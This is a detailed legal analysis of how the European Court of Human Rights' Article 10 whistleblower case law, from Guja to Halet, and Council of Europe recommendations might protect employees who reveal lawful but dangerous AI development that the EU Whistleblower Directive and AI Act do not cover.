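# Whistleblowers on lawful but dangerous AI development under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights

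## What Article 10 can cover that the EU whistleblower directive does not

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. Since 2008 the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to some whistleblowers, meaning people who disclose confidential information from their workplace because they believe the public has an interest in it. European Union (EU) Directive 2019/1937 (the Directive) protects people who report breaches of EU law in a list of fields. Article 10 has no such list, and a person can in principle rely on it even if the employer has broken no law. A company can build, test or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system lawfully and still create a credible risk of serious harm to the public. An employee who reveals this may have no protection under the Directive.

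### The Convention and the Court

The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU. The Council's members include all 27 EU states as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and other countries. The EU can pass legislation that binds its members, whereas the Council of Europe works mainly through treaties, which each state chooses whether to ratify, and non-binding recommendations.

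The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Court) hears complaints that a state has breached the Convention. It cannot hear complaints against companies, but it can examine whether a state did enough to protect an employee of a private firm. Applicants must first use the remedies available in their own country. A Chamber of seven judges decides most cases that are not straightforward. Either side may then ask for the case to be referred to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, whose judgments carry the most authority.

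The process is slow. The applicant in *Halet v. Luxembourg*, the European Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on whistleblowers, passed sixteen of his employer's confidential documents to a journalist in late 2012. He applied to the Court in 2018, received a Chamber judgment in 2021 and won before the Grand Chamber in February 2023.

### The text of Article 10 and the three questions

The first paragraph of Article 10 gives everyone the right to freedom of expression, which includes holding opinions and receiving and imparting information "without interference by public authority and regardless of frontiers". The second allows states to restrict this right because exercising it carries "duties and responsibilities", and lists the purposes for which they may impose conditions or penalties. These purposes include protecting national security, public safety, and the reputation or rights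 of others, preventing crime, and preventing the disclosure of information received in confidence.

An interference is a measure that restrains or punishes expression, such as a criminal conviction, an injunction or dismissal from a public post. The Court asks three questions about it, all of which come from the second paragraph:

1. Did the law provide for the interference, in terms clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of what they do?
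2. Did the interference pursue one of the aims on the list?
3. Was it "necessary in a democratic society"?

A state that loses on any of the three questions has violated Article 10. In whistleblower cases, states seldom have much trouble with the first two, because most countries have rules on professional secrecy or an employee's duty of loyalty, and the listed aims cover protecting an employer's reputation and confidential information. The argument is usually about the third question, whether the measure was proportionate. The state must have had relevant and sufficient reasons for the measure, and the measure must have gone no further than those reasons justified.

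*Whistleblowers and freedom to impart and to receive information* (2024), a factsheet on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, includes two cases that illustrate this. In *Marchenko v. Ukraine* (2009), a teacher had publicly accused his school's director of misappropriating public funds, without enough proof. The Court accepted that the authorities could convict him of defamation for what he did at a public picket, but it found a violation because his one-year prison sentence was excessive, even though it was suspended. In *Bathellier v. France* (2010), an employee of the national electricity and gas company lost his job after he wrote to the prefect, the state's local representative, about dilapidated electricity networks and the danger they posed to the public. The Court rejected his complaint as manifestly ill-founded, in particular because he had exaggerated and had mixed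 in personal considerations. A warning is therefore not protected just because it concerns public safety. In whistleblower cases, the Court now answers the third question using six factors, called the Guja criteria after the 2008 judgment that introduced them.

The Court also leaves national authorities some latitude in striking the balance, called the margin of appreciation. National courts are closer to the facts and have the first responsibility for applying the Convention, so the Court reviews their decisions rather than deciding each case afresh. The margin is narrower where the speech concerns a matter of public interest, and it also depends on how well the national courts weighed the competing interests. In *Langner v. Germany* (2015), two German labour courts had carefully considered a municipal employee's freedom of expression before upholding his dismissal, and the Court accepted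 their reasons. In *Halet*, the Luxembourg courts had taken too restrictive a view of the public interest and had looked only at the harm to the employer. The Grand Chamber weighed the interests itself and reached the opposite result.

### What the Directive protects

By contrast, whether the Directive applies depends first on whether the subject of the report is on its list. The fields named in the extracts in the *Halet* judgment include product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, public health, consumer protection, personal data and the security of network and information systems. The Directive also covers breaches that affect the EU's finances or its internal market.

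The Directive covers more than illegal acts. Article 5 defines a "breach" as an act or omission that either is unlawful in one of these fields or defeats the object or purpose of the rules. The clearest example of the second kind, which Article 2 names expressly, is an arrangement that follows the letter of a corporate tax law but exists to secure an advantage contrary to its purpose. Article 6 requires only that the person reporting had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope, so a mistaken report can still qualify for protection. The preamble extends protection to reports of breaches that have not happened yet but very probably will. Article 2(2) also lets member states protect reports on other matters, so employees in some EU countries may have more protection than the Directive requires.

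Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, recently extended the Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, changed several other dates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the regulation kept both Article 87 and the general date. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also gives 2 August 2026 as the day the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began to enforce the Act.

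These dates leave two gaps. The duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots, had applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year someone reporting a breach of them could not invoke Article 87 and had to rely on another field, such as product safety or data protection, or on more generous national law. For high-risk systems, the whistleblower protection comes before the duties. The amended Act postpones the main requirements for AI used in areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts to 2 August 2028. Until those dates, a company that ignores the requirements does not infringe them, however dangerous its system is.

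### AI conduct that can remain lawful

Conduct outside the AI Act can still be unlawful, because criminal law, data protection law and product safety law continue to apply. An employee who reports that the training of a model breached EU data protection rules, for example, can use the Directive. But a system can also comply with the Act and still be dangerous. Under Article 82 of the Act, a national authority that finds that a compliant high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require the company to remove the risk. An employee who noticed that risk before the authority did would have had no infringement to report.

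A whistleblower could argue that such a system defeats the purpose of the Act, which under Article 1 includes protecting health and safety, and that the second half of the Directive's definition of a breach therefore covers it. The argument is stronger where a company presents a commercial product as research to escape the rules than where it has followed rules that turn out to be inadequate. Article 87 also refers to "infringements" of the Act, a word that does not fit the second situation well.

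**Research and testing before release.** Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development that takes place before a company markets a system or model or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law still applies. A laboratory could therefore train a model with hazardous capabilities, and test it carelessly on its own premises, without infringing the Act. The 2026 amendments keep this distinction. From 2 December 2026, they prohibit AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. For providers, the ban covers marketing such a system or putting it into service, and recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that it should not stop them from developing the technical capability to generate images and similar material.

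It is less certain which stages of development the exclusion covers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on the Act's scope, notes that it could cover every stage, from early experiments through to safety training, or only some. He adds that providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before its release. Once a model comes under those duties, reckless development could infringe the Act even before release. This matters most for the largest developers, but it offers little protection to an employee whose company abandons a dangerous model before release or never intended to release it.

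A separate exclusion, in Article 2(6), covers systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act does not define "scientific research and development". Pistillo reads it narrowly, as research that is not aimed at a product, and draws on EU chemicals law for the idea that such work happens on a laboratory scale under controlled conditions. One of his examples is the "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to show a harmful tendency so they can study it. He considers that work exempt, but not research meant to improve a company's next commercial model.

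AI companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. OpenAI, for instance, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act applies to this practice. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies it "for own use in the Union", which would seem to cover a company whose staff in the EU work with an internal system. The case is less direct for general-purpose models, because Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. Recital 97 partly fills this gap by treating a model as placed on the market once the provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

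The same recital also supports the opposing argument, because it exempts a company's own model where the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and where nobody's rights are affected. It is debatable whether a model that helps to design the next commercial model meets these conditions. Pistillo concludes that the Act can coherently be read to cover most internal use, which is a defensible reading, but he does not claim that it is settled. He contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

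Article 6 of the Directive protects people who reasonably believe that their information falls within its scope, so an employee who reports dangerous internal use might keep protection even if a court later decides that the Act did not apply. Serious legal arguments that the Act applies would help to show that the belief was reasonable. But this point is untested, and an employee who knew that the conduct was lawful and objected to it anyway could not rely on it.

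**Defence and national security.** The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. The word "exclusively" leaves room for dispute about systems that also have civilian uses. Article 3 of the Directive also preserves member states' responsibility for national security and leaves the rules on classified information unchanged. Article 10 of the Convention has no equivalent exclusion. National security is one of the aims that can justify an interference, so the Court may give it great weight, but it does not rule out a claim at the outset. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the Court found that Romania had violated Article 10 by convicting an intelligence officer for releasing top-secret recordings of intercepted telephone calls. However, that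 officer had exposed illegal activity, and a person who reveals a lawful weapons programme would have a harder case.

**Development outside the EU.** The United Kingdom and Switzerland are parties to the Convention but not members of the EU, so the Directive does not bind them. The AI Act can still apply to companies there. Article 2(1) covers providers that market a system or model in the Union, wherever they are based, and foreign providers or deployers whose system produces output for use in the Union. A London company that trains a model, uses it only in London and sends none of its output to the EU would fall outside these provisions. British law then determines whether the company's conduct is lawful and, in the first instance, whether an employee who reveals it is protected. A 2019 resolution of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, quoted in *Halet*, listed both countries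 among the states with general or partial whistleblower laws. An employee whom those laws do not protect can still invoke Article 10.

In all of these situations, an employer might dismiss or sue the person who spoke, or a prosecutor might charge them, and the Directive might not protect them. *Halet* gives some reason to think that the Convention could. The documents in that case concerned the tax practices of multinational companies, and the employer had done nothing illegal, but the Grand Chamber still found the applicant's conviction disproportionate. The Court does not appear to have ruled on a disclosure about AI, so whether a person punished for revealing lawful but dangerous AI development can rely on Article 10 has to be inferred from cases about tax, health care, policing and other fields.

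## How the Court built its test, from Guja to Halet

The Court built its whistleblower test over fifteen years, mainly in two Grand Chamber judgments, *Guja v. Moldova* and *Halet v. Luxembourg*. Between the two, a Chamber judgment, *Heinisch v. Germany*, first took the test beyond the civil service. All three applicants lost in their national courts and won in Strasbourg. Their cases came progressively closer to the situation of an AI company employee. Guja was a civil servant who exposed what he believed was a crime, Heinisch worked for a company that a public authority owned, and Halet revealed the lawful business of a private firm.

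### Guja v. Moldova: political pressure on prosecutors

The events behind the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008) began in 2002, when the Moldovan Prosecutor General's Office was investigating four police officers. Former detainees had accused them of ill-treatment and unlawful detention. The officers wrote to the president, the prime minister and the deputy speaker of parliament, Vadim Mişin, to ask for protection from prosecution. Mişin forwarded their letter to the Prosecutor General with a note on parliamentary notepaper. He asked whether the Deputy Prosecutor General was fighting crime or the police, and asked the Prosecutor General to get personally involved and solve the case "in strict compliance with the law". The office later dropped the investigation.

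In January 2003 the president publicly called on law enforcement officers to ignore pressure from officials. A few days later Iacob Guja, who headed the office's press department, sent a newspaper copies of Mişin's note and of a letter to the prosecutors from a deputy interior minister. The deputy minister wrote that one of the four officers had a 1999 conviction for illegal detention, abuse of power and extracting a confession by violence, that an amnesty had spared him the fine, and that he was back in his job. Neither letter was marked confidential. The newspaper printed pictures of both beside an article accusing Mişin of intimidating prosecutors.

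Guja admitted that he was the source. The office had meanwhile dismissed a prosecutor it suspected of giving him the letters, and Guja wrote again to say that the prosecutor had not done so. In March 2003 the office dismissed Guja too, saying that the letters were secret and that he should have consulted the heads of other departments before releasing them. He sued for reinstatement and lost twice. Moldova's Supreme Court held that freedom of expression did not include obtaining information by abusing one's position.

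The Moldovan government told the Strasbourg Court that this was a dispute about employment rules and had nothing to do with expression, since Guja had written neither the letters nor the article. The Court disagreed, because Article 10 also protects people who pass on information from others. It had never before dealt with a civil servant who made internal information public, so it had to work out the principles. It started from the duty of loyalty, reserve and discretion that employees owe their employers, which is especially strong for civil servants. Against this it set the fact that an employee may be one of very few people who know what is happening at work, and so may be the person best placed to warn others. To decide which consideration should prevail, it set out the six Guja criteria:

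1. Channel: whether the employee had another effective way to raise the problem, such as telling a superior or a competent authority, before going to the public.
2. Authenticity: whether the information was genuine, and whether the employee checked it as carefully as the circumstances allowed.
3. Good faith: whether the employee acted in the public interest, or out of a grievance or the hope of personal gain.
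4. Public interest: how important it was for the public to have the information.
5. Detriment: how much harm the disclosure caused. In *Guja* this meant harm to the employer, and since *Halet* it has meant all the harm.
6. Severity of the sanction: how heavily the employee was punished, and whether the punishment would deter others from speaking (the chilling effect).

All six criteria favoured Guja. Moldova had no law on whistleblowing and the office had no procedure for it, so he could report only to his superiors. The Prosecutor General had known about Mişin's note for about six months and had shown no sign of responding to it, so the Court accepted that going to a newspaper could be justified. Nobody disputed that the letters were genuine. They concerned the separation of powers, a senior politician's conduct and the government's attitude to police brutality. The Court acknowledged that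 the article might have damaged confidence in the prosecutors' independence, which the public has an interest in maintaining, but it considered the information about undue pressure more important. It found no sign that Guja had acted out of a grudge or for personal advantage. The office had chosen dismissal, the heaviest penalty available, and because the press had covered the case, the dismissal could deter civil servants well beyond the office.

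The Court found a violation of Article 10. Guja lost his job a second time after the judgment, and in *Guja v. Moldova (no. 2)* (2018) the Court found another violation.

The principle the Court stated in 2008 covered reports of "illegal conduct or wrongdoing" by public employees. Guja argued that Mişin had committed an offence by interfering in a criminal investigation, while the government called the note normal correspondence between state bodies. The Court did not decide whether Mişin had broken the criminal law, so even in this first case the whistleblower did not have to prove a crime. The Court said only that the note could have put pressure on the prosecutors, and went on to consider how much the subject mattered to the public.

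### Heinisch v. Germany: a nurse and a state-owned company

In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse who cared for elderly people in a Berlin nursing home owned by the health care company Vivantes. Between January 2003 and October 2004, she and her colleagues regularly told management that they were understaffed and overburdened, and that nobody was documenting services properly. The health insurance fund's medical review board inspected the home and found serious shortcomings in care. Heinisch then lodged a criminal complaint against Vivantes, which dismissed her without notice in February 2005.

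The German labour courts ultimately upheld the dismissal. The Federal Constitutional Court also refused to set it aside, and Heinisch spent almost seven years fighting the dismissal, according to *Heinisch vs. Germany* (2012), an article from the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group. On 21 July 2011 a Chamber in Strasbourg held unanimously that Germany had violated Article 10, according to *Court Germany* (2011), a Council of Europe news item from the next day.

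The Chamber followed the Guja criteria. It found the information clearly of public interest, because nursing-home patients are often unable to defend their own rights and nursing staff are likely to be the first to notice inadequate care. The public interest outweighed the company's interest in its reputation and business. An employer could expect staff to use internal channels first only if those channels worked. Heinisch had not gone straight to the media or handed out flyers to attract as much attention as possible, which supported her good faith. According to a summary in the German law journal HRRS, the Chamber also held that nobody who files a criminal complaint in good faith can reasonably be expected to foresee whether the investigation will lead to charges. Dismissal without notice could discourage Heinisch's colleagues and other employees throughout the nursing sector from reporting.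 The German courts had therefore failed to strike a fair balance.

Descriptions of Heinisch's employer, Vivantes, differ even within the Court's own publications. In its information note on the case, the Court refers to a "private employer" in the heading and then explains that the Land of Berlin, the city's state government, owned most of the company. *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, the Court registry's summary of the case law, calls Heinisch a private-sector employee in one place and lists her case under the public sector in another. Both labels have some basis, because Vivantes was a private-law limited liability company owned mostly by a public authority.

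*Heinisch* showed that the *Guja* criteria apply to an employment contract under private law, but two features of the case limited its reach. First, when the Chamber weighed the public interest, it referred specifically to care provided by a state-owned company. Most AI developers are not state-owned, so in 2011 one could still argue that their employees were in a different position. Second, Heinisch had alleged a crime, even though the problem she described was largely a shortage of staff. Neither limit applied in *Halet*.

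### Halet v. Luxembourg: lawful tax arrangements at a private firm

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), an accountancy firm that prepared tax returns and obtained advance tax rulings for multinational companies. In such a ruling, the tax authority agrees beforehand how it will apply the law to a company's future operations. Halet said he coordinated a team of five and that his work was central to the firm's business. The Luxembourg government described him as an administrative employee who collected, scanned and sent out tax returns.

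An auditor whom the judgment calls A.D. had leaked documents from PwC before Halet did. In October 2010, the day before he left the firm, A.D. copied 45,000 pages, including 538 folders of tax rulings, and the following summer he gave them to a television journalist. After the first programme about the rulings was broadcast in May 2012, Halet offered the journalist more material. He passed him fourteen tax returns and two covering letters through the drafts folder of a shared email account. The journalist used some of them in a second programme in June 2013. In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the documents from both men online, and the affair became known as Luxleaks. PwC traced the sixteen documents to Halet and dismissed him that December.

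After PwC complained, an investigating judge charged both employees and the journalist. In 2016 the Luxembourg District Court convicted Halet of offences that included theft from his employer and breach of professional secrecy. It gave him a suspended nine-month prison sentence and a fine of EUR 1,000. It gave A.D. a suspended twelve-month sentence and a fine of EUR 1,500, and acquitted the journalist.

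On appeal, Halet and A.D. asked to be treated as whistleblowers. The Court of Appeal found that Luxembourg's own whistleblower provisions did not apply, so it applied Article 10 directly and assessed each of the Guja criteria. It accepted that the revelations had opened a public debate on corporate taxation, that the documents were genuine, that Halet had acted in good faith and that the media had been his only realistic option. Halet failed only on the balance between the public interest and the harm to PwC. The first programme had already revealed the practice of tax rulings, and in the judges' view the fourteen tax returns added nothing "essential, new and previously unknown". They also noted that he had picked the companies because they were famous. They therefore refused him the whistleblower defence, but treated his motives as a mitigating circumstance and reduced his sentence to the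 fine alone.

The Court of Appeal accepted A.D.'s defence for giving the rulings to the journalist but not for copying them, because he did not yet intend to publish them when he copied them. The Court of Cassation, Luxembourg's highest court for such appeals, overturned that decision in January 2018, reasoning that the defence would be ineffective if it covered handing over documents but left the employee open to punishment for taking them. It dismissed Halet's appeal the same day.

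Halet lost in Strasbourg too in May 2021, when a Chamber found no violation by five votes to two. The Chamber thought the phrase "essential, new and previously unknown" might be too narrow in other circumstances, but here regarded it as part of a thorough balancing exercise. It considered the fine relatively mild and saw no real chilling effect.

The Grand Chamber reversed this result in February 2023 by twelve votes to five. Like the Court of Appeal, it accepted that the documents were authentic and that Halet had acted in good faith. It also accepted his decision to go to the media, since an internal report would have been pointless when the conduct was legal and was the firm's normal business. The disagreement was about the public interest, the harm and the penalty.

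In assessing the public interest, the Grand Chamber held that a debate does not end with the first revelation and that it may take several warnings before the authorities respond. Tax rulings and the corporate structures behind them are hard for most people to follow, but any taxpayer can understand a tax return, and the returns of well-known companies showed the public how the system worked in practice. The Grand Chamber therefore counted Halet's choice of companies in his favour, though the Court of Appeal had seen it as a weakness.

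The Grand Chamber changed the criterion on harm. The Court had developed the criterion of detriment to the employer in cases about public authorities and state-owned companies, where the damage was itself public. For a private firm, the Grand Chamber counted every harmful effect of the disclosure, including effects on other people and on the public. PwC had suffered some damage to its reputation, but after a difficult year its turnover and workforce had grown. The disclosure had also affected the firm's clients, and Halet had taken data and broken a rule of professional secrecy that exists for the public's benefit. The Grand Chamber found that the public interest in the disclosure outweighed all of these harms. It then considered the dismissal and the fine together and concluded that the conviction was disproportionate.

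Halet had also asked the Court to define "whistleblower", to presume in favour of people who met the definition, and to drop the criterion of harm to the employer. The Court declined to define the term, kept its case-by-case approach and retained the harm criterion in its wider form. His victory therefore created no legal status that an employee can acquire before speaking out.

### How the Court puts the criteria together

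The European Court of Human Rights described its method in paragraph 170 of *Halet*. It examines each criterion separately, without ranking them or following a fixed order. The order had varied from case to case, apparently without affecting the outcome. The Court decides whether the punishment was proportionate only after it has considered all the criteria.

The Court assesses the criteria together because they depend on each other. Someone who checks a document carefully before releasing it has a stronger case on both authenticity and good faith. In *Soares v. Portugal* (2016), the Court refused to find good faith where a member of the National Republican Guard had passed on a rumour without any evidence. The choice of recipient can likewise affect how the Court assesses both the channel and the motive.

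A single failing can still decide the overall assessment. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a doctor was dismissed after reporting a colleague for suspected euthanasia. The Court accepted that he had acted in good faith and that the matter was of considerable public interest, but it found no violation of Article 10 because he had not checked his suspicion as far as he could have. The Court has never assigned weights to the criteria, so the outcome is hard to predict for an employee who is strong on some and weak on others.

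The Strasbourg Court begins with the national judgment, asking whether the judges applied its criteria, weighed the competing interests and gave sufficient reasons. If they did, it needs strong reasons to replace their view with its own. Inadequate reasoning can lead to a violation by itself if it prevents the Court from checking whether the national judges applied the right standards. In *Halet*, the Grand Chamber did the balancing itself because the Luxembourg courts had taken a narrow view of the public interest and given an incomplete account of the harm. An employee therefore faces a harder task in Strasbourg if the national courts reasoned carefully than if they ignored Article 10.

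### The dissenters' objection

Four of the five dissenting judges in *Halet* (Ravarani, Mourou-Vikström, Chanturia and Sabato) objected to how the majority used this method. They agreed that the Guja criteria needed revision and approved of most of the changes. The fifth, Judge Kjølbro, disagreed with the majority for extending the public interest to information that merely contributes to a controversy, which the other four also criticised.

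The four judges argued that the majority claimed to refine the criteria but changed them substantially, and then measured the Court of Appeal's 2017 judgment against the new version. In their view, the Luxembourg judges could have met those criteria only by chance. The majority praised the Luxembourg judges for trying to apply the existing case law faithfully, but still found that Luxembourg had violated the Convention.

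The dissenters did not rule out applying a new rule to old facts, as the Court had done in *Sergey Zolotukhin v. Russia* (2009), a case about the right not to be tried twice for the same offence. In their view, the Grand Chamber should have gone directly to the facts, done its own balancing and then asked whether the national result was still justified. They also suggested that the Court consider giving itself the power to limit the effect of its judgments in time, a power the EU's Court of Justice already has.

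The objection is strongest on the question of harm. Before *Halet*, the criterion was detriment to the employer, which the Court of Appeal had examined. The majority faulted it for leaving out PwC's clients, the prevention of theft and professional secrecy. All of these count against disclosure, so the omission cannot have disadvantaged Halet. The dissenters found it surprising that the majority gave so much more weight to the case against disclosure and still decided in his favour.

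It is less persuasive on the public interest. The majority's point that new information can contribute to an existing debate came from earlier judgments, including *Dammann v. Switzerland* (2006). The Court of Appeal had also found that the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest without assessing how large that harm was, which would have been a weakness under the old criteria too. The Grand Chamber therefore had some grounds to intervene that did not depend on the changes it made. But the Chamber had the same case law, and a majority of its judges thought the Court of Appeal's reasoning was good enough.

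National courts can now read the revised criteria in *Halet*, so the problem should mainly affect judgments from before February 2023. It could return if the Court revised the test again, for example to deal with a new kind of disclosure.

### Cases since Halet

The registry of the European Court of Human Rights lists *Guja* and *Halet* as the two leading cases in its case-law summary, last updated on 28 February 2026. The later judgments in the summary apply the principles from those cases, refer to them or mark their limits. In *Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia* (2024), the national courts had ordered a man to pay damages for defamation for reporting a former colleague's alleged corruption in private correspondence with the colleague's superiors. The Court treated him as a whistleblower, although he had left the workplace, and found a violation. In *Gadzhiyev and Gostev v. Russia* (2024),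 a police officer and a Moscow Metro employee had lost their jobs after publicly criticising problems in their departments. The Court treated the case mainly as one about reporting irregularities in the public sector, but took its whistleblower case law into account and again found a violation.

In *Boronyák v. Hungary* (2024), an actor had told journalists about the terms of his own contract, in breach of a confidentiality clause. The Court held that this was not whistleblowing, because he was not trying to uncover wrongdoing and was not one of a small group who knew the facts. It found no violation of Article 10.

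The facts of *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024) are closer to an AI researcher's situation. A private chemical factory dismissed a senior researcher without notice after he disclosed sensitive information about the company in an interview with a journalist. The Court found a violation of Article 10, but according to the registry it did not consider whether he was a whistleblower. The judgment shows that a researcher at a private company can win under Article 10, but not how the six criteria would apply to one.

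## What the Council of Europe recommends that governments enact

The Court rules on individual cases, usually years after an employee was dismissed or lost in court. The Council of Europe has also advised its member governments to pass laws that protect whistleblowers. The Committee of Ministers, which represents those governments, adopted the main text, Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)7, on 30 April 2014. The Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014) contains the recommendation, its 29 principles and an explanatory memorandum.

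### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

The recommendation defines a whistleblower as anyone, in the public or private sector, who learns through their work of "a threat or harm to the public interest" and reports it or makes it public. A second definition limits this to information about "acts and omissions", so the employee must point to something that somebody did or failed to do, but need not show that it was illegal. The memorandum gives a breach of the law as only one example of what a whistleblower might report, alongside harm to a service's users, the wider public or the organisation itself. A company's decision to test a hazardous AI model without adequate safeguards could fit this definition even if no law required the safeguards.

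Under Principle 2, national law should cover at least violations of law and human rights and "risks to public health and safety and to the environment". Because these risks are listed separately from violations of law, a state that protects only reports of illegal conduct falls short of the minimum.

Beyond that, each state decides what is in the public interest. The drafters deliberately left the term undefined because they expected governments to agree on much of its content but not all of it. They loosely equated it with the welfare or well-being of the public. Norway defines it in simple terms, while Romania and the United Kingdom list broad categories. The drafters' list of information that typically deserves protection includes corruption, abuse of authority, risks to health and safety, and cover-ups. It mentions gross mismanagement only for public bodies and charitable foundations.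 An employee who believes that a private AI company is recklessly managed would therefore do better to describe the resulting danger to people than the bad management.

Under Principle 2, states should also specify the scope of their law explicitly, so that people can tell before they speak whether it covers them. A detailed list is easier to use, but it can omit a danger that nobody foresaw when parliament passed the law.

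The drafters justified letting states define the public interest by citing *Former King of Greece v. Greece* (2000), in which the Court said it would respect a legislature's view of the public interest unless that view was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". That passage is about social and economic policy, and the Court gives states less latitude over speech on matters of public concern, as *Halet* showed. An employee left unprotected by a narrow definition in national law may therefore still win in Strasbourg.

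Principle 5 allows states to give whistleblowers weaker rights over information about national security, defence, intelligence, public order and international relations. According to the memorandum, however, states may not leave these whistleblowers without any protection or potential defence. The restriction depends on the information and not on the person's job, so it can also cover an engineer at a company that builds AI for the military.

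The memorandum also summarises the Tshwane Principles, which 22 organisations and academic centres drafted in 2013 as guidance on national security and the right to information. Under these, the law should protect public servants and contractors who reveal government wrongdoing to the public, provided they revealed no more than necessary and reasonably believed that the benefit to the public outweighed the harm. They must also have tried to report the wrongdoing first, unless that would have been futile or dangerous. A person who exposes a lawful but dangerous weapons programme might not qualify, because there may be no wrongdoing to reveal. Under the Principles, the state should still not punish that person if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy.

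### Channels, mistakes and confidentiality clauses

Principle 14 lists three channels: reports within the organisation, reports to regulators, law enforcement and supervisory bodies, and disclosures to the public, for example through a journalist or a member of parliament. Principle 17 encourages people to use the first two. But the Recommendation sets no order of priority, partly because constitutional rules on free expression would make one impossible in some countries. The circumstances of each case determine which channel is most appropriate. The Court, by contrast, in principle treats public disclosure as a last resort.

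Principle 24 qualifies this freedom of choice. If an employer has an internal reporting system and an employee goes public without using it, national law may take this into account when deciding on the remedy or the level of protection. The memorandum adds that the employer may not dismiss the employee for not using the system.

The second channel may not work well for lawful dangers. Principle 9 calls for effective mechanisms to act on reports, and the drafters recognised that regulators need suitable powers and resources. But where no rule covers a particular AI risk, there may be no regulator with the power to act on it. An employee could then argue that reporting to a regulator would have achieved nothing.

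Under Principle 22, a person should not lose protection merely because they misjudged the importance of the information or because the threat never materialised, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was accurate. This matters for AI because many warnings concern harm that may never happen. A researcher who accurately reports test results but overestimates what the model could do would keep protection, provided the belief was reasonable.

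The drafters worded Principle 22 so that neither motive nor good faith would affect protection, whereas the Court still examines both. A footnote in the memorandum is more generous, saying that only someone who knows the information is false should lose protection. A sincere but careless person would be protected under the footnote but not under Principle 22, which requires reasonable grounds for believing the information. The principle carries more weight because the Committee of Ministers adopted the recommendation but only took note of the memorandum, as the Council of Europe's *How to protect whistleblowers?* records.

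Under Principle 11, employers should not be able to use a person's legal or contractual obligations, such as a confidentiality agreement, to prevent or punish a public interest disclosure. The drafters extended this to settlement agreements, so a departing AI researcher could not give up the right to disclose in exchange for severance pay. They also clarified that the recommendation creates no right to reveal confidential information unrelated to the threat being reported. A researcher who published source code to prove that a company had skipped a safety test might go too far if an internal email would have proved the same thing.

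Other principles cover what happens after a disclosure. States should prohibit retaliation in any form, including indirect measures such as action against family members. If a whistleblower shows reasonable grounds to believe that a dismissal or other detriment was retaliatory, the employer should have to prove that it was not. Courts should be able to grant temporary relief while a case continues, and whistleblowers should be able to rely on their disclosure as a defence in civil, criminal and administrative proceedings.

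### What the Parliamentary Assembly added

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, states its own position in resolutions and makes recommendations to the Committee of Ministers. It addressed whistleblowing before the Committee did, and has since asked for more than the Committee was willing to accept.

In Resolution 1729 (2010), the Assembly invited states to review their laws in line with a set of guiding principles. In a companion recommendation, it asked the Committee to draw up guidelines, which led to the 2014 text. The Whistleblowers Blog's *European Parliament votes to protect whistleblowers* reprints the resolution, though the headline confuses the Assembly with the EU's parliament. The resolution's opening paragraph describes whistleblowers as people who sound the alarm to stop "wrongdoings that place fellow human beings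 at risk". The Assembly therefore included danger from the beginning but tied it to wrongdoing, a link that is absent from the 2014 definition.

Alongside Resolution 2060 (2015), the Assembly sent the Committee a recommendation, *On ensuring the protection of whistleblowers* (PACE, 2015). In it, the Assembly welcomed CM/Rec(2014)7 as "an important step in the right direction" but also wanted a binding convention. The Committee replied in January 2016 that promoting the existing recommendation would be more appropriate than starting to prepare a treaty, according to the Council of Europe's (2022) evaluation of CM/Rec(2014)7. The Assembly asked again in 2019, and the Committee reaffirmed the importance of the existing recommendation.

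The 2019 request accompanied Resolution 2300, which the Assembly adopted on 1 October 2019 with 128 votes in favour and 18 abstentions, according to Agence Europe. In the provisional version, the Assembly called for a definition that covers both individuals and legal entities, and information they learned of "either directly or indirectly". It kept the phrase "a threat or harm to the public interest" and listed it separately from crimes and other breaches of the law, so lawful dangers were covered too. The definition is narrower than the Committee's in that it requires good faith. The report behind the resolution also proposed a network of independent national authorities, legal support funds and a right of asylum for whistleblowers, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Council of Europe report on Improving the Protection of Whistleblowers*.

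### How far governments have complied

The Council of Europe's European Committee on Legal Co-operation, which had prepared the 2014 recommendation, sent governments a questionnaire in March 2021 for the 2022 evaluation. Slightly fewer than half, 23 states, replied. All identified some form of protection, and 18 said the recommendation had been very useful or adequate in helping them review their systems. But seven had no dedicated whistleblower law: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Monaco, Poland and Russia, then still a member. Germany said it had not implemented the recommendation.

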